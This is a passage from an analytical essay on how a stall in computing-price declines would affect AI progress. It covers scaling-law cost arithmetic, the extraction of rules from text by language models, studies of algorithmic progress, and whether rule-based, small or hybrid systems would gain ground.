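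These forecasts mostly concern the total amount of computing, which so far has depended more on budgets than on prices. The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the largest training systems have become about 160 times as powerful in four years, or 3.55 times a year. If the computing each dollar buys grew by 49% a year, spending must have grown about 2.4 times a year to account for the rest. Spending can't grow that fast for long, since a company that spent $100 million on a training run would need to spend $100 billion eight years later to get a thousand times the computing through budget growth alone.

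On this evidence, a few years of flat or rising computing prices are quite possible, but a lasting end to price declines before 2030 looks unlikely. Nobody has a reliable forecast beyond 2030. A slowdown in the growth of training systems seems more likely than a lasting end to price declines, because it requires only that budgets stop multiplying.

### The arithmetic of a stall

How much it would matter if computing stopped getting cheaper depends on how quickly learned systems improve with more of it. Suppose a system's error is proportional to compute to the power −0.1. Multiplying compute by 1,024 (2^10) then halves the error. If prices halve every two years, a company can afford that on its original budget after 20 years, but if prices stop falling, it would need a larger budget.

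The answer depends heavily on the exponent, which is an assumption. With an exponent of 0.2, halving the error takes 32 times the compute, or ten years of falling prices. With 0.05, it takes about a million times the compute, or 40 years.

Few companies would try to halve an error in one step. Computing for the hypothetical learned system in the first section cost $10,000 when a billion operations cost a cent. Each time its owner uses more computing to cut the remaining error by a tenth, the bill is multiplied by about 2.87.

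| Error left | Computing bill | Extra cost of this step | Hours of work the same money buys at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10,000 | – | – |
| 90% | $28,700 | $18,700 | 370 |
| 81% | $82,300 | $53,600 | 1,070 |
| 73% | $235,900 | $153,600 | 3,070 |
| 66% | $676,500 | $440,700 | 8,810 |
| 59% | $1,940,300 | $1,263,800 | 25,300 |

Suppose that people can also remove a tenth of the error by hand, at a cost of 2,000 hours, or $100,000, each time. Machines are cheaper for the first two steps, and people are cheaper after that. If computing prices halve every two years, machines become the cheaper way to take the third step after about 15 months, the fourth after a little over four years and the fifth after seven. The boundary between machine work and human work moves by about one step every three years. If prices stop falling, the boundary stays where it is, and anyone who wants a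 better system has to pay for people's time.

This assumes that the hand work doesn't get harder, which XCON's history gives little reason to believe. If each step by hand also took 2.87 times as many hours as the last, machines would stay cheaper at every step in the table, even if computing stopped getting cheaper. A stall in computing prices therefore favours human work only where returns to human work diminish more slowly than returns to computing.

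In the cost formula, the extra hours can go into reducing the number of operations or improving the examples instead of writing rules. An engineer who finds a training method that needs a tenth of the operations cuts the error by about a fifth for the same computing bill, roughly as much as the first two steps in the table. The method may help every other system of the same kind, while a rule about giraffes helps only the animal program. LeCun's group spent its time this way when it restricted the connections in its digit reader.

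### What has changed since 1975

If computing stopped getting cheaper today, researchers would still be in a much better position than the builders of MYCIN were. An H100 chip cost about $26,000 in 2025, Epoch AI estimates, and *Slowdown After 2028* puts its speed at 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second. At a tenth of that speed, it could train AlexNet in about 40 minutes. The same training would have cost at least $12 billion in 1970. By late 2025, the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped about 20 million of them, also by Epoch AI's estimate. Learning methods would therefore remain affordable for speech, images and text, for which they were unaffordable or barely affordable in the 1970s.

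Trained models can also be copied. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that training GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would take a single H100 GPU more than 600 years at full speed. But once a model's weights are published, others can use it without paying for the training again. SemiAnalysis reports fast-growing use of such open models, including GLM and Kimi K2.5. EMYCIN, the nearest equivalent in the 1970s, came without any knowledge.

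Copied models go out of date. Garrido-Merchán and Puente, whose experiment appears below, report that a language model still described Pope Francis as alive 15 days after his death. Updating a model takes computing, so updates would not get cheaper in a stall. An editable database of facts, an old symbolic tool, is a cheap way to avoid those updates.

Recorded examples are far more plentiful too. Scientists now have more publications and measurements than they can read, and a public database holds predicted structures for over 200 million proteins. These records would remain and keep growing even if computing stopped getting cheaper. The supply is limited, though, and *Slowdown After 2028* cites a "data wall" for language models, alongside computing, as a reason to expect slower progress.

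Learning methods that work on small machines are also standard knowledge now. DENDRAL's own field is an example. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how the Stanford project went on to build Meta-DENDRAL, which learned rules from examples for interpreting mass spectra. In the 1990s and 2000s, chemists who wanted to predict a molecule's effects moved from hand-made rules to statistical regression and methods such as random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. A chemist with a few thousand measurements and no money for a large network would now try one of these first. Few AI researchers would have considered doing the equivalent in 1975.

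### Getting rules out of text

The change that most helps rules themselves is that language models can write them. King, who built a laboratory robot that formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast, argues that this removes the main weakness of expert systems. Most explicit human knowledge is in written text, and until recently there was no practical way to turn large amounts of it into formal rules. He proposes that language models translate the text and that other programs and people check the result.

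The soybean rule about root rot illustrates his procedure. A farming handbook might contain the sentence "Rhizoctonia root rot causes brown cankers below the soil line."

1. A language model finds the sentence and identifies the disease, the symptom and its position on the plant.
2. It writes the claim in a formal language and matches its terms to a standard list, so that "canker" means the same thing in every rule.
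3. A checking program looks for errors of form and for contradictions with what the knowledge base already contains.
4. The program stores a link to the handbook, and a person or an experiment settles anything still in doubt.

The handbook sentence in this example gives a symptom of a known disease, but a diagnostic rule has to infer the disease from the symptom, and other diseases may cause brown cankers too. A rule that reversed the sentence would pass the checks in step 3 and still give wrong diagnoses. King concedes that extraction is imperfect, especially where papers rely on complicated tables, figures or unstated conditions. Extraction also can't recover knowledge that nobody has written down, such as the part of the soybean pathologist's skill that he couldn't put into words.

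Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2025), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested a simpler version. Their program starts from a topic, such as the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, and asks a language model for related concepts and the relations between them. It repeats the question for each new concept down to a chosen depth and writes the answers as facts in Prolog. Of 250 facts they checked, 99.2% were correct. They calculated with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90.6%.

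That is accurate for work that once took specialists and engineers many hours. But many of the relations are as loose as "related to", which is hard to get wrong, and the test counted false facts but did not check which important ones were missing. Unlike the MYCIN trial, it also did not compare the resulting program with a specialist on real cases.

Cyc's 30 million assertions took about 2,000 person-years, or roughly eight minutes each. If a language model proposed them and a person checked each one in a minute, the checking would still take about 250 person-years. Without checking, an error rate of 0.8% would leave 240,000 false assertions. Extracting knowledge with a language model makes hand-built knowledge much cheaper, but wages remain its largest cost.

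Language models also write ordinary programs. This reduces the hours needed to build a rule-based system, but also those needed to prepare data and train a small network, so it doesn't by itself favour rules.

### Whether better methods need more computing

The main argument that the lesson of the 1970s would apply again is that the turn to hand-coded knowledge coincided with Moravec's flat line in computing power. But the programs at Leeds and Illinois show that the flat line did not force anyone to write rules. A stronger version of the argument is that if new learning methods help only when computing grows, a stall would stop progress in methods as well as in machines, and people would have to look for improvements elsewhere.

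Researchers measure a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much computing the old method needs to reach the same performance. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had produced a gain of about 22,000 for language models between 2012 and 2023. If the price of computing had stopped falling, most of that gain might not have happened, depending on where it came from.

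Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure the effect of each improvement by training small language models and removing or replacing one component at a time, such as the function inside the units or the method of adjusting weights. Most of the changes made a difference of less than a factor of 2. Multiplying all the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the improvements measured together gave only 7.9, because their effects partly overlapped.

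The team then compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced, at different sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 352-fold gain from the change of design. A better division of computing between larger models and more text gave a further 3.7-fold gain. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the progress in the reconstruction, measured on a logarithmic scale.

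A laboratory that could afford only small experiments would therefore have measured the transformer's gain as about 8 rather than several hundred. This supports the view that progress in methods depends on growing compute. But the models had at most 29 million weights, far fewer than those of 2023, so the largest figures are extrapolated well beyond the data. The reconstruction also gives a total gain of only 3,360, compared with Ho's estimate of 22,000, though Whitfill has argued that Ho's figure may be about ten times too high.

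Earlier studies disagree about whether a better design changes how fast the error falls as compute grows. Hestness and colleagues in 2017 and Bansal and colleagues in 2022 found that design made little difference, but Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers improved faster than LSTMs in a speech task. In image recognition, better methods cut the computing needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, according to Hernandez and Brown, though the people who found those methods had growing budgets for their experiments.

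Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, ask whether language models would keep improving if computing power stayed at its current level. They separate methods that help at any scale from methods that help mainly at large scale. When they trained small models of two sizes, the methods that help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. The others made the smaller model worse and made little difference to the larger one. They also cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took 2.8 million hours of chip time to train, while a comparable model from Meta took 30.8 million hours on better chips. They note that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. They conclude that restricting hardware would slow progress but not stop it.

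Both teams measured gains below 10 at small scale, so they differ mainly in emphasis. With the assumed exponent of 0.1, a gain of 3.5 lowers the error by about 12% and a gain of 7.9 by about 19%, while a gain of 22,000 would lower it by 63%. If those small-scale gains are a fair guide, a decade of better methods with no further fall in the price of computing would equal two of the steps in the table instead of nine or ten.

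This probably makes the outlook too gloomy, because a stall would keep computing at its present level, not shrink it to that of a small experiment. Methods that work well at today's scale would remain useful, and researchers could keep looking for more. They would miss methods whose advantage appears only at scales nobody could afford, though it is unknown how many of those exist.

### Rules, small models or hybrids

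People could respond to a lasting stall in at least three ways, and each should leave different evidence.

| Outcome | What people would do | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules return | Specialists write rules from scratch, without a learned model | New hand-written programs match learned ones on speech, images or text at a lower total cost |
| Small learned models spread | Engineers train compact models for single tasks, often on the answers of larger ones | Methods keep improving at fixed compute, and companies move routine work off large models |
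| Hybrids spread | Learned models draft rules and code, and people and checking programs correct them | Rule bases grow while the hours of specialists' time per rule fall |

A general return to rules is the least likely outcome. People would have to give up methods that already work on hardware they already own, and the calculation above favours hand-built rules only if they avoid the growing difficulty that XCON's team met. Rules will stay in use where they were never replaced, as in configuring complicated products, so their use there would not be evidence that computing had stopped getting cheaper.

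Cost favors small learned models, especially if running costs matter more than training costs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running AI systems on benchmark tests has stayed flat or risen even though a dollar buys more performance, because the systems have become larger and do more reasoning for each answer. So far, users have spent their savings on better answers. If those savings stopped, many would probably look for a smaller model that was good enough.

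Hybrids of hand-built methods and language models are already spreading while computing gets cheaper, so their growth during a stall wouldn't by itself show that the stall had caused it. *An Autonomous Scientific Knowledge Generation Framework for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) combines fixed rules, older language-processing methods and language models to extract findings from papers, on the grounds that none of them is sufficient alone. *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (2026) tests how well language models can fill in an ontology, a formal scheme of concepts and relations, and finds that the ontology's logical rules could catch implausible values in the models' output.

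Sun expects symbols to last for a different reason: people will still need rules, specifications and contracts to understand and control machines, however rich the machines' internal models become. At Sun's junction, self-driving cars could coordinate without a traffic light, but a pedestrian would still need one to cross. Sun also describes a trade-off in which machines need less explicit reasoning as their models get richer. If a stall in computing stopped models from getting richer, that need would stop shrinking, but Sun's argument doesn't imply that it would grow again.

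The cost of running large models could still bring back explicit rules in one form. Suppose a company has a million invoices to sort, and using a language model costs a cent for each, or $10,000 in all. The company could instead have the model write an ordinary program once to sort them, and pay someone $1,000 for 20 hours of testing. The program would consist of explicit rules, like an expert system of 1980, and would cost almost nothing to run. The longer the price of computing stayed flat, the more companies would find this worthwhile, but they wouldn't need knowledge engineers to interview staff and write the rules.
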